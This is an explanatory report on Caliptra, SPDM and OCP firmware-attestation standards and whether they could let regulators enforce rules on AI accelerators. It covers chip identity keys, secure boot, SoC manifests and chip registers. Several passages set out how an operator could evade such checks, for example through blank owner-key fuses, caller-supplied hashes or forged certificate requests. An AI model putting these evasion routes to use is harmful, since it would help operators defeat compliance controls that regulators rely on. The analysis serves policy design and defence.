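# Caliptra, OCP and SPDM: industry standards for attested accelerator firmware, and whether they could carry a governance rule

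## What firmware admission means and who writes the standards

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Like other data-centre chips, it depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. Firmware admission means deciding which firmware a chip may run, and which chips a larger system will accept based on the firmware they run.

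Cloud companies and chipmakers have spent several years writing shared standards for this job. Caliptra is an open-source security block built into data-centre chips. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a set of messages that a device uses to prove its identity and report its firmware. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body, publishes requirements for data-centre hardware and runs a review programme. The people behind these efforts wanted to protect cloud companies from tampered equipment. A regulator or a treaty inspector might want to use the same technology to hold a cloud company to a rule about what its accelerators may run.

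### What firmware controls

NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) explains that firmware usually sits in a device's permanent memory, so it survives a loss of power. On an accelerator, it typically runs before any of the owner's own software. It starts the memory and the links to neighbouring chips, sets clock speeds and power limits, and opens or closes the debug ports. Some of it keeps running afterwards and supplies the rest of the server with readings such as temperature, faults and how busy the chip is.

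Suppose an authority wanted accelerators to enforce a limit on how many can be linked together, or to count the hours they run at full load. Fixed circuits could do part of this, but a designer would more likely put the limit or the counter in firmware, because firmware can be changed after the chip has shipped. Anyone who can replace the firmware, though, can remove the limit and have the chip keep reporting that it is in place.

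A chip has to measure its configuration as well as its code, according to the Caliptra 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware consortium that maintains the project. The specification gives the example of debug access, where one setting can let an operator read unencrypted data belonging to any customer on the chip.

### One changed file

An imaginary accelerator has a two-megabyte firmware file. One byte in it limits the chip to linking with 64 neighbouring accelerators. If somebody at the data centre changes that byte to 255, the file's name, length and version label stay the same.

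A hash can reveal that firmware has been edited. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 384 bits for the common function SHA-384. Changing one byte of the file flips about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. But comparing hashes only helps someone who already knows the correct one. If the correct hash is stored in a file next to the firmware, whoever edited the firmware can edit that file too.

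Digital signatures deal with this. The vendor, meaning the company that designs the chip and signs its firmware, hashes the genuine file and signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make a valid one for the edited file. The editor's only remaining option is to sign the edited file with a different key and give the chip the matching public key. To block this, the vendor records its public key, or more often a hash of that key, in the chip's fuses, which are tiny switches that nobody can change back once the factory has set them.

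In secure boot, code that the factory has fixed in the chip checks the public key against the fuses and the signature against the key, and starts the firmware only if both checks pass. The edited file never runs. In measured boot, the chip hashes each piece of code before running it and stores the hash, which engineers call a measurement, without necessarily blocking anything. Here the edited file may run, but the chip has a record of it. Chips commonly protect that record by folding each new measurement into the stored value. If *R* is the stored value, *m* the new measurement and *H* the hash function, the update is

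*R* ← *H*(*R* ‖ *m*)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Later code can add to *R*, but it has no way to wind *R* back and hide what ran earlier.

The component that performs the first check is the root of trust. No earlier component checks it, and a flaw in it undermines every later result.

An outsider can't use a record inside the chip until the chip reports it, a step called attestation. The chip signs its measurements with a key that only it holds, and an outside verifier compares them with reference values, the published measurements that approved firmware should produce. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* defines attestation by its outcome, as establishing that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised changes.

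If the vendor makes the same one-byte edit, perhaps at a large customer's request, and signs the result, secure boot accepts the file. The edit still changes the hash, so a verifier with a list of approved hashes would notice, but one that checks only for the vendor's signature would not. A genuine but outdated file with a known flaw raises a similar problem because its signature remains valid. The Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats v1.0* (2020) lists outdated firmware, stolen signing keys and unsigned code as threats. Because a signature shows only who vouched for a file, a firmware rule that relies on signatures alone allows anything the holder of the signing key chooses to sign.

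### Who decides what counts as approved

Every check in the example needs a list of keys, hashes or devices. The rule behind the list, called an admission policy, determines which firmware or workloads a device may run, or which devices a system accepts.

OCP's model has two places for such a policy. As OCP described it when releasing its first security specifications, each device first checks its firmware's signatures against the system owner's policy on who may sign. The server's main root of trust then collects measurements from all the devices and compares them with further policies on which measurements are acceptable. Under OCP's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a server may respond by admitting a device in full, admitting it in a reduced capacity, excluding it or disabling it.

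In this design, the owner, meaning the company that operates the chip, writes the policy. The vendor also has influence, because it chooses what to sign. A policy authority is a third party, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector, that sets an admission policy but neither makes nor owns the chip. OCP's division of roles might leave room for one. The device's owner decides who has the authority to update the device, and the updater's key controls the list of keys that may sign firmware. An outside body could in principle hold the updater's key, but only with the owner's permission, which is a weak basis for a rule that the owner may come to dislike.

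### What each effort contributes

Caliptra is a root of trust built into a chip to give it an identity, measured boot and attestation. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* project page describes a complete package of specification, circuit design, permanent start-up code and firmware, intended for data-centre processors, including GPUs and TPUs. The block occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, by the figures in the 2.0 specification, and it starts and generates its chain of keys in under 200 milliseconds. Anyone may read and reuse the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the designers want chipmakers to adopt it without modification.

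Caliptra is built into the chip because a separate security chip on the circuit board communicates with other chips over exposed wires. CHIPS Alliance concedes that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass the separate chip's detection by inserting a device into those wires. The designers kept Caliptra's scope narrow so that rival companies could agree on it. In the original design, Caliptra measures and reports while other parts of the chip control the boot. Version 2 adds a mode in which Caliptra also authorises the rest of the chip's firmware.

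Companies have agreed on the Caliptra design, but it is still some way from being built into accelerators. The 2.0 specification lists commitments for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips. Nvidia co-founded the project and contributed to the specification, but the list includes no Nvidia products.

SPDM is a protocol in which one device sends a request and another answers with certificates and signed measurements. DMTF, an association of technology companies, publishes it, and engineers from Intel, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Cisco and others worked on the first version. SPDM works with or without Caliptra. On a chip that has both, Caliptra can sign for an SPDM program running elsewhere on the chip. The DMTF working group limited the first specification to supplying information for enforcing a security policy; it "does not specify individual policy decisions".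 This is mostly good for governance, because the protocol does not require the policy to come from the owner, and an inspector with a way to reach a device could send it the same request as a cloud company does.

OCP contributes requirements and reviews. Facebook started the organisation in 2011 to bring open-source methods to hardware, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022). OCP's attestation specification defines what device makers' products must be able to prove and how platform builders should use the proof.

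Attestation can show that a chip runs a particular firmware file, but not whether that file is badly written or contains a back door. OCP's review programme, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), addresses this gap. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, described how independent reviewers would examine where the code came from, how the vendor developed it and whether it has known kinds of vulnerability, and would then publish a short signed report. Before the programme, each cloud company commissioned its own audits and few others saw the results. A policy authority could match a public report to a firmware measurement and use it directly, where it would otherwise have to inspect the vendor's code itself or take the vendor's word.

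### How the standards developed

The DMTF published version 1.0 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2019) on 22 December 2019. OCP's attestation specification followed on 4 November 2020, and Open Compute Project (2020) announced it the next week, together with documents on secure boot and on threats. Version 1.1 of the OCP specification, from June 2023, added a profile for using SPDM.

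AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia released Caliptra as a 0.5 specification in October 2022. In its announcement, the Open Compute Project linked Caliptra to confidential computing, a set of techniques for keeping a customer's data secret even from the company that runs the servers. Because confidential computing already requires hardware to guard against the operator, the commercial work is closer to the governance problem than the phrase "supply chain" suggests. However, it protects a paying customer, and the operator sells that protection willingly.

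Caliptra joined the CHIPS Alliance, part of the Linux Foundation, on 13 December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Since then, OCP has published the major revisions of the specification, while the CHIPS Alliance hosts the code and its working documents. Version 1.0 came out in March 2024.

Microsoft and Google launched S.A.F.E. with OCP in October 2023. AMD was among the first companies to prototype a published review, for its Instinct MI300X line of AI accelerators. At that stage, reviewers had a common process but little guidance on what each type of device should achieve. OCP provided that guidance in January 2026 with device-specific requirements named S.O.L.I.D., according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

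SPDM reached version 1.4 in May 2025. Caliptra 2.0 came out in July 2025 with the subsystem that can authorise other firmware, and the hardware code for Caliptra 2.1 followed on 15 October. The features CHIPS Alliance (2025) listed for 2.1 include stronger protection against future quantum computers and support for transferring a chip to a new owner, whose endorsement the code then needs. The 2.1 specification page, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is still labelled "Version 0.1" and has placeholders for missing text, so the 2.0 document is the more reliable reference.

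SPDM became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706, in February 2026. A joint ISO and IEC committee adopted it through a procedure for specifications that an outside body has already written, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). A government that wants to refer to SPDM in a regulation can now cite an international standard. The DMTF announcement gives the adopted version as 1.3.1, which DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* version list dates to July 2024, so the standard does not include anything new in version 1.4.

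### Two purposes for the same machinery

A cloud company fills its servers with parts from many suppliers and often configures them on demand. The OCP attestation specification opens with the questions such a company has about these parts, such as whether a network adapter still contains the firmware its manufacturer installed and whether a memory controller has the latest patch. The company wants each part to prove its state because procurement contracts are not enough to establish this. Similarly, in Caliptra's use cases, the manufacturer should be able to vouch for the firmware, and the owner should be able to ensure that only authorised updates reach the device.

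One of OCP's opening questions is closer to public policy: which country's certified cryptographic algorithms does a storage unit implement? A state sets that requirement, and attestation supplies the evidence. But the cloud company asks the question and decides what to do about the answer.

For the governance purpose, suppose a government licenses the sale of accelerators abroad on condition that they run only firmware with a working limit on group size, like the 64 in the example above. The owner may have a strong commercial reason to run something else. The technical steps look almost the same as before, but the owner is now the party being checked.

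| | Checking a supply chain | Enforcing an outside rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the admission policy | The owner | A policy authority |
| Possible adversaries | Suppliers, intruders, thieves | The same, plus the owner and perhaps the vendor |
| Who needs the evidence | The owner's own servers | Somebody outside the company |
| Who acts on a bad result | The owner, in its own interest | Somebody who can act against the owner's wishes |

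OCP allows a trusted external service to act as the verifier, so letting an outsider read the evidence would fit its model. The last row of the table is harder to accommodate, because in OCP's scheme the owner's platform applies every remedy to the owner's device.

### Five questions

Whether the standards could carry a governance rule depends on five narrower questions.

1. Can an outsider identify the chip? If the authority cannot tell one accelerator from another, an owner could let a single compliant chip answer on behalf of a thousand others. Each chip needs its own key, and the authority needs grounds to believe that a genuine factory put it there. OCP's threat document assumes a secure manufacturing facility at this step.

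2. Can anything stop unapproved firmware from starting? Secure boot can, provided that "unapproved" means "lacking the right signature". An outside rule needs some way into that check, whether through a key of the authority's own or through a vendor that agrees to sign only what the authority permits.

3. Can an outsider learn what ran? A measurement describes code as it was when the chip recorded it. OCP left attacks on running firmware out of scope in 2020, and an attacker who takes over approved firmware an hour after start-up may leave its measurement unchanged.

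4. Does anything happen when the answer is bad? SPDM carries the evidence and leaves the response to others. A chip with Caliptra's subsystem can also take part in firmware updates and recovery, but CHIPS Alliance says of these functions that a physical adversary can "trivially nullify" them wherever a designer puts them.

5. Does the arrangement hold against the owner? This is where the commercial origins of the standards matter most. OCP's threat document does cover someone who rewrites a memory chip by hand or tampers with the root of trust itself. For tampering with the rest of the circuit board, it assumes that physical security keeps the attacker away. The owner provides that physical security, and an owner bent on evasion is already inside the building. Caliptra's designers assume a tougher opponent, one who might pour liquid nitrogen over the chip to make it misbehave, but they exclude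 attacks that involve taking the lid off the package. A company with tens of thousands of accelerators can afford to open a few.

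## Giving each accelerator an identity that outsiders can check

Caliptra gives each accelerator chip its own private key. To check a chip's identity, the authority sends it a random number, the chip signs the number, and the authority checks the signature against the public key it has on file. A compliant chip can't impersonate another, because it can sign only with its own key. A serial number would be a poor substitute, because anyone who has read it can repeat it.

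Caliptra produces these keys with a method called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. In its simplest form DICE is a single keyed hash, according to Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a guide from a Google project for embedded software. A keyed hash combines a secret with a message. Nobody without the secret can predict the result, and nobody can work back from the result to the secret. In DICE, the message is a measurement of the code that the chip is about to run:

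new secret = keyed hash of (old secret, measurement)

The chip passes the new secret to that code and locks away the old one. The code can then repeat the step for whatever it loads next.

### From the fuses to the running firmware

Caliptra starts from a unique device secret, a 512-bit random number. The fuses hold it in encrypted form, and the key that decrypts it is part of the chip's circuitry. When the chip powers on, the hardware decrypts the secret, the start-up code uses it once, and the chip erases the decrypted copy until the next time it powers on. If *K* is the keyed hash, the calculation that CHIPS Alliance documents comes down to four steps, leaving out some fixed labels:

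*S*₁ = *K*(device secret, a fixed label)

*S*₂ = *K*(*S*₁, random data from the owner)

*S*₃ = *K*(*S*₂, measurement of the boot code and security settings)

*S*₄ = *K*(*S*₃, measurement of the runtime code)

Each result is the seed for a key. *S*₁ gives the initial device identity (IDevID), the manufacturer's permanent identity for the chip. *S*₂ gives the local device identity (LDevID), which the owner can renew. *S*₃ gives an "alias" key for the boot code, the first code on the chip that the vendor can change after manufacture. *S*₄ gives another alias key for the runtime code, Caliptra's main firmware.

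Each key signs a certificate for the next key down. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a description of its holder. The vendor signs the IDevID certificate at the top, so a verifier that trusts the vendor can follow the signatures down to the code that is running now. The start-up code erases the IDevID private key as soon as that key has signed the LDevID certificate, and the LDevID private key after it has signed the next one, so firmware that loads later never has access to either.

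### When one byte changes

If the vendor changes one byte of Caliptra's runtime code and signs the new file, the file's hash changes and *S*₄ becomes an unrelated number. The chip then has a new runtime key, with a new certificate that lists the new hash. The keys above it don't change. The edited code can't recover the old key, because that would require *S*₃, which the boot code does not pass on.

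Altered boot code would be more dangerous, since boot code measures the runtime code and a malicious version could report a false hash for the runtime code. But the malicious boot code would have a different *S*₃, and its own certificate would list its true hash, because start-up code that nobody can change issues that certificate. A verifier therefore has to approve the boot code before it can rely on anything further down the chain of certificates.

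| Change | IDevID | LDevID | Boot-code key | Runtime key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte of runtime code | Same | Same | Same | New |
| One byte of boot code | Same | Same | New | New |
| Higher security version number | Same | Same | New | New |
| Different firmware-signing key for the owner | Same | Same | New | New |
| New random data from the owner | Same | New | New | New |

The byte that limited an accelerator to 64 neighbours in the earlier example is in the accelerator's main firmware, not in either of these files. Caliptra measures that firmware but does not run it. Changing the byte alters none of the four keys, but Caliptra records the firmware's hash separately and reports it in a signed statement that traces back to the same chain. An authority can use the identity chain to check which accelerator the statement came from, and use the statement to check the limit.

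### What the certificates contain

The IDevID certificate identifies the chip and contains nothing about its firmware. It holds the public key and a 128-bit serial number from the manufacturer, and it expires on 31 December 9999. The LDevID certificate, which covers the key the owner can renew, has much the same content.

The boot-code certificate would be the most useful one to a policy authority. Its flags show whether the factory has finished configuring the chip and whether the chip is open to debugging. It also lists the signed firmware's security version number, which the vendor raises when it fixes a serious flaw, and a counter stored in the chip's fuses. The chip rejects firmware whose number is below the counter, so a verifier can compare the two to see whether the chip would still accept an older release.

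The same certificate contains a hash of the boot code and another hash covering several settings, including the debug lock, whether the version check is switched off, and the hashes of the vendor's and owner's firmware-signing keys. Because CHIPS Alliance's 2.0 specification combines these settings into one hash, a verifier can't read the owner's key from the certificate. It has to know which key to expect, recompute the hash and compare the two.

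The runtime certificate is shorter and contains the firmware's security version number and the hash of the runtime code. Both alias certificates take their start and end dates from the signed firmware file. If the vendor and the owner both set dates, the owner's take precedence, so an authority could not rely on a vendor's end date to end a permission it had granted.

The measurement fields follow the format published in Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024), so an authority would not need separate software to read each vendor's certificates. The format may still change. Trusted Computing Group released a draft of version 1.3 for public comment in July 2026.

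### Two signature algorithms

Caliptra 2.x signs its certificates with both ECDSA P-384 and ML-DSA-87. ECDSA is the established algorithm, but a large enough quantum computer could work out its private keys from the public ones. ML-DSA relies on a different mathematical problem that no known quantum algorithm can solve efficiently. CHIPS Alliance says it uses both for quantum resistance. Nobody can replace a chip's IDevID key, so the key has to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use.

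The 2.0 specification describes two signatures on each certificate, but the start-up code issues two parallel certificates at each layer, one for ECDSA and one for ML-DSA. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the factory also issues two certificates for the IDevID, one with a 96-byte ECDSA signature and the other with a 4,627-byte ML-DSA signature.

Keeping ECDSA lets older verifiers keep working and limits the damage if someone finds a flaw in the newer algorithm. A verifier gets that protection only if it requires both certificate chains to be valid, because accepting either one makes it only as secure as the weaker algorithm. Using both algorithms does not protect against a leak of the device secret, because both sets of keys are derived from it.

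### In the factory

Caliptra 2.0 allows two ways of generating the device secret. The chip's own random number generator can produce it, in which case nobody outside the chip needs to see it. Alternatively, an outside machine can generate the secret and the factory writes it into the fuses, as in version 1.0. CHIPS Alliance's 2.1 draft adds the option of mixing a number from the chip with one from the factory. An authority should prefer a secret that comes at least partly from the chip, because a factory that supplies the entire secret could keep a copy.

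Next, the factory's test equipment gets a certificate signing request, which contains the IDevID public key, from the chip. The equipment forwards the request to a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant computer for storing and using keys) on an isolated network. There the vendor's certificate authority, which issues its certificates, signs the IDevID certificate. The equipment then moves the chip into its production state, from which it can't return to the manufacturing state.

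In version 1.0, the certificate authority had no built-in way to tell whether a request came from a Caliptra block. CHIPS Alliance concedes that an attacker in the supply chain could submit their own request and impersonate a block. The attacker would then have a genuine vendor certificate for a key that is not inside any chip. An ordinary computer with that key could evade a firmware rule by reporting whatever firmware the rule required.

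In Caliptra 2.0, the chip uses a secret from the vendor to add a keyed hash to its certificate request, and the security module checks the hash before it signs. This stops an outsider with access to the production line from getting a forged request signed, but not somebody who has the vendor's secret. CHIPS Alliance also leaves each vendor to check whether its equipment could write one device secret into several chips, which a register would then count as one.

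According to the provisioning guide, companies can use the Caliptra trademark without following any of its advice. The guide also does not cover the security of the factory's own systems. The Caliptra name on a chip is therefore no evidence that the chip was provisioned carefully. An authority would need to inspect the factory or rely on someone else's inspection.

### Random data from the owner

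The LDevID protects the owner in case the device secret leaks before the chip arrives. Someone who copied the secret at the factory or in transit could compute the IDevID private key and impersonate the chip from anywhere. When the chip arrives, the owner has it write fresh random data, which the specification calls field entropy, into spare fuses. After a reset, the chip has a new LDevID that depends on both the device secret and the new data, so the copied secret alone is not enough to compute it. The owner records this LDevID and rejects any other, even one with a valid IDevID signature.

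This depends on the owner recording the genuine new key when the chip arrives. The thief can already sign as the IDevID by then, so CHIPS Alliance warns owners not to rely on the IDevID signature alone to verify that key. If the owner records it over a network, someone who can intercept the connection might substitute their own LDevID. The method also fails if someone reads the fuses after the owner has written to them, for example while the chip is away for repair.

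The chip has room for 32 bytes of this data. The 2.0 specification describes the space as two 16-byte slots in one passage and as four 8-byte slots in another, and the provisioning guide lists four. Each fuse can be programmed only once, so when an owner fills a slot, later owners cannot use it. CHIPS Alliance does not expect a second-hand buyer to find any slots free. The chip still works when all the slots are full. Owners may also leave them all blank, but the LDevID is then no better protected than the IDevID.

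A policy authority also has to consider that the owner might cheat. An owner who chose the random data may know it, and if the vendor also kept the device secret, the two companies could together recreate the chip's LDevID in software. Neither could do it alone without breaking into the chip. The risk of collusion is another reason to prefer secrets that the chip generates itself.

### Building a register of chips

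*ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit that would keep a register of AI chips and their owners, starting with a unique identifier that it receives when a chip is made. Caliptra's IDevID public key would be a good identifier, but the manufacturer's serial number would not be enough by itself, because the Open Compute Project's format for attestation evidence makes the device identifier optional and groups it with claims that a verifier typically can't check.

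The simplest register relies on the vendor's certificate authority. The registrar needs only the vendor's root public key to recognise any chip whose certificates lead back to that key. Nobody has to alter the chip or visit the data centre. But the vendor decides which keys to certify as belonging to chips, and the registrar can't tell how many chips exist unless the vendor provides a list of the certificates it has issued.

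The US government is about to depend on a vendor in a similar way, because Nvidia will supply both the chips and the tool that checks them. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

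A regulator could instead certify the chips' keys itself. OCP's draft specification on identity provisioning, which CHIPS Alliance follows for Caliptra, allows several organisations to certify the same device, each under its own root key. The specification is intended for data-centre operators and their tenants, but nothing in it excludes a regulator. The regulator would still have to rely on the vendor's assurance when it certifies a chip, perhaps with an inspector present at the machine. After that, a break-in at the vendor's certificate authority would not affect the chips the regulator had already certified.

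A certificate for the LDevID keeps working after firmware updates, but one for the boot-code key stops working when the boot code, the security settings or the owner's signing key changes. This enforces part of a firmware rule, though it also means the authority must issue new certificates for every chip after each legitimate update to the boot code. If the owner reinstalls the old code, the old key returns and the old certificate works again. To ban a flawed version permanently, the authority must therefore revoke the certificate by some other means, and the draft does not cover revocation.

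Issuing certificates remotely has a weakness much like the one in the version 1.0 factory, because a standard SPDM signing request does not prove which device it came from. The OCP draft adds a command that wraps the request and a fresh random number in a second signature, made with a key the verifier already trusts. Several parts of the draft are still blank, including the details of installing the finished certificate. Storage is less of a problem, because CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* leaves one of its four slots unused, and an authority could also keep the certificates in its own database.

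The remaining option is an allowlist, a list of the public keys, or their hashes, that the authority recognises. CHIPS Alliance suggests one to owners for LDevIDs because Caliptra has no general service for revoking those certificates. OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust, and its *Device Attestation* describes how an owner with its own certificate authority keeps a table matching each chip's manufacturer identity to its owner identity. A policy authority could add the owner's name and the declared site to such a table. It could stop recognising a chip by deleting one entry, and the chip would not have to store anything.

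Vendors may object to handing over the list because it shows how many chips they have made. Pigweed notes this drawback and describes an alternative in which the manufacturer keeps the list and runs a web service that reports only whether a given key is valid. This would protect the vendor's sales figures, but the authority wouldn't know the total number of chips and so couldn't tell if any were missing.

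An allowlist that starts from the vendor's records looks like the most practical first step because it needs no changes to the chip and no new standard. The authority could later add its own certificates for chips where it wants to detect boot code changes automatically.

### Resale and location

The vendor's certificate does not reveal resale, because a chip's IDevID stays the same when its owner changes. An allowlist reveals a sale only if the buyer or seller reports it, or if a chip on one company's list turns up at another company. A certificate that the authority issues for the boot-code key is better at revealing resale, because it lapses when a buyer installs its own firmware-signing key. But a buyer who wants to stay hidden can keep using the seller's key.

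The industry has been making chips easier to resell, with less of a record of each sale. In OCP's design for transferring ownership, which CHIPS Alliance supports in Caliptra's start-up code, neither the vendor nor the previous owner authorises the new owner. The seller returns the chip to a default state, which erases the seller's firmware keys, and the next owner installs new ones. The designers dropped authorised transfers because they would create work for companies with very large fleets. An authority that wanted notice of every sale would be asking the industry to restore authorisation, and the same companies would probably resist.

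None of the three registers can show where a chip is, because a signature proves that the private key took part in the exchange but carries no information about location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a mechanism for detecting smuggled chips. The draft's options are facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips.

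A chip's identity key would make a location signal harder to fake. If an authority's server sends a random number and gets a signed reply in 10 milliseconds, the round trip can't have been longer than about 3,000 kilometres, even at the speed of light, so the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. The method can often rule out a distant country, but it can't distinguish between neighbouring buildings.

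Inspectors can be more exact by having each chip in the room sign a random number and comparing its key with the register. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March 2026 version of the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which might give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. With a register, inspectors would at least know which chips they should have found, though not whether a missing chip had been sold, switched off or destroyed. The register would also have no entry for a chip that the factory never reported.

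## Deciding which firmware may start

An authority can use a register to learn which accelerators exist, but a registered chip can still run firmware that breaks a rule. Secure boot can prevent this, and Caliptra always applies it to its own firmware. Whether Caliptra also applies it to the accelerator's main firmware, which would contain a rule like the 64-neighbour limit, depends on how the chipmaker has integrated Caliptra.

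### Passive mode and subsystem mode

In passive mode, the only mode in Caliptra 1.x, the accelerator's own start-up code controls the boot. It fetches the first firmware file, sends the file's hash to Caliptra and then runs the file. That firmware does the same for the next file, and so on until the chip is ready for work. Caliptra stores the hashes but doesn't compare them with a list or block anything.

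Suppose someone changes the limit in the accelerator's main firmware from 64 to 255. On a chip in passive mode, only the chipmaker's own secure boot can stop the edited file from running. If it runs, a verifier can detect the change afterwards from Caliptra's record, as long as the firmware that loaded the file sent the true hash. CHIPS Alliance's threat table lists false measurements from the rest of the chip but leaves the mitigation column blank. Caliptra's start-up code can also take only eight measurements before its main firmware is running, and a chip that needs more has to turn attestation off until the next full restart.

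Subsystem mode adds a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which handles the chipmaker's own start-up tasks. The boot then goes like this:

1. A management processor on the server's circuit board sends Caliptra's firmware to the chip. Caliptra's start-up code checks the firmware and starts it.
2. The management processor sends the SoC manifest (SoC stands for "system on a chip"), a signed list of the hashes of firmware images that Caliptra may authorise for the rest of the chip. Caliptra checks the signatures and measures the manifest.
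3. The management processor sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra puts it in memory that the MCU can't yet access, hashes it and compares the hash with the manifest.
4. If the hashes match, Caliptra sets a "go" bit and the MCU runs its firmware.
5. The MCU fetches the rest of the chip's firmware and has Caliptra authorise each file against the manifest.

The edited file fails at step 5, because its hash isn't in the manifest.

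The protection is stronger at steps 3 and 4 than at step 5. Caliptra's shared hardware keeps the MCU from accessing its own firmware until the check has passed. For the other processors on the chip, including those that do the AI arithmetic, CHIPS Alliance requires that firmware must not run before Caliptra authorises it, but lets each chipmaker decide how to ensure this. The more careful design connects the go bit to a wire that physically holds a processor back. A chipmaker can instead let the MCU's firmware read Caliptra's decision and release the processor, but then the rule depends on that firmware acting on the decision. An authority would have to examine the design of each accelerator model to know which method it uses.

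### The checks on Caliptra's own firmware

Caliptra's firmware arrives as a single file in both modes. The file contains the boot code and the runtime code, a table with a hash of each, a header with a hash of the table, and the public keys and signatures. The vendor and the owner sign only the header, so the chip has fewer signatures to verify. Changing one byte of the code still makes the file invalid, because the code no longer matches its hash in the table.

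CHIPS Alliance lists twelve steps for checking the file, which come down to seven:

1. The start-up code hashes the vendor's list of keys and compares the result with the fuses. It then confirms that the key in use is on the list.
2. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner hash stored in the chip, if there is one.
3. It confirms that the fuses don't mark the vendor's key as revoked.
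4. It verifies the vendor's signatures on the header.
5. It verifies the owner's signatures on the header.
6. It compares the table with the hash in the header, and then the boot code and runtime code with the hashes in the table.
7. It compares the firmware's security version number with the counter in the fuses, and rejects a lower number.

A failure at any step stops the boot. If the chip is already running and the file was an update, Caliptra keeps running its existing firmware.

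The vendor and the owner each sign the firmware twice, once with ECDSA and once with a quantum-resistant algorithm, either ML-DSA or the older LMS. According to CHIPS Alliance's description of the 2.1 start-up code, all four signatures must be valid. Once the chip has a fixed owner key, neither company can start new Caliptra firmware without the other's signatures.

The vendor's list of keys has room for four ECDSA keys and either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys, so that the vendor can revoke a stolen key and continue with another. The vendor can sign firmware with any one ECDSA key and any one quantum-resistant key on the list. If the vendor added an authority's keys to this list, the authority could sign firmware, but it couldn't block firmware that the vendor signed, because the chip wouldn't require the authority's signature.

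### When the owner fuse is blank

Chipmakers can choose whether to provide fuses for the owner's key hash, and an owner can leave them blank. If the stored hash is zero, the start-up code skips the comparison in step 2. It still verifies the owner's signatures in step 5, but against public keys that came in the same file as the signatures.

Anyone who can supply the boot files can then act as the owner. They take a genuine Caliptra release, which the vendor has already signed, add their own public keys and sign the header with the matching private keys. The resulting file passes every check. As the owner, they can also sign a SoC manifest, which lets them decide what the rest of the chip runs unless the vendor requires its own signature on manifests.

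A verifier that expects a particular owner would detect the change in the boot-code key. But the chip doesn't stop the boot, so an authority that relied on the owner's signature would have to make sure the chip had a fixed owner key before the accelerator went into service.

### The SoC manifest

The manifest can list up to 127 firmware images. According to CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, each entry has the image's hash, an identifier, the memory address where the image belongs, the go bit that releases it, and a few flags.

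The vendor and the owner can each have a separate pair of keys for signing manifests. They use their main firmware-signing keys only to endorse these manifest keys, so the main keys can stay in secure storage most of the time. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* describes two commands that use the manifest. With SET_AUTH_MANIFEST, other firmware on the chip sends the manifest to Caliptra, which checks the endorsements, then the signatures on the list, and stores the entries. With AUTHORIZE_AND_STASH, that firmware requests authorisation for one image at a time. Caliptra returns a result showing that the image is authorised, that it isn't, or that its hash is wrong, and normally also stores the hash as a measurement.

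The firmware requesting authorization for an image can supply the image's hash or have Caliptra read the image from memory and compute the hash. An authority should require Caliptra to compute it. Otherwise, malicious firmware could send the hash of the approved image, which has a limit of 64, and then load the one with a limit of 255.

The owner must sign the list in every manifest. The vendor must always sign an endorsement, which covers a flag that determines whether the vendor must sign the list too. If the flag is set, Caliptra requires a signature on the list from the vendor's manifest key. Otherwise, the owner alone decides what goes on the list, and CHIPS Alliance says the vendor "releases ownership of enforcing any specific FW in execution".

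When the flag is cleared, the vendor's endorsement doesn't cover the list of images, so the owner can attach it to any list. The format has no field for a customer's name, a particular chip or an expiry date, so the endorsement also works for any other owner whose chips have the same vendor keys. A vendor that later agreed to enforce a government's rule would first have to retire every such endorsement it had given out. Raising the minimum version number for manifests might do this, because in the current format the vendor's endorsement typically covers the manifest's version number.

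Another flag applies to individual images and turns off the hash comparison. If it is set in the entry for the accelerator's main firmware, Caliptra would authorise any file with that identifier, including an edited one, even if the entry has the correct hash for the approved file. Nobody can set the flag after the manifest is signed, but an authority that checked only the hashes before approving the manifest would miss it.

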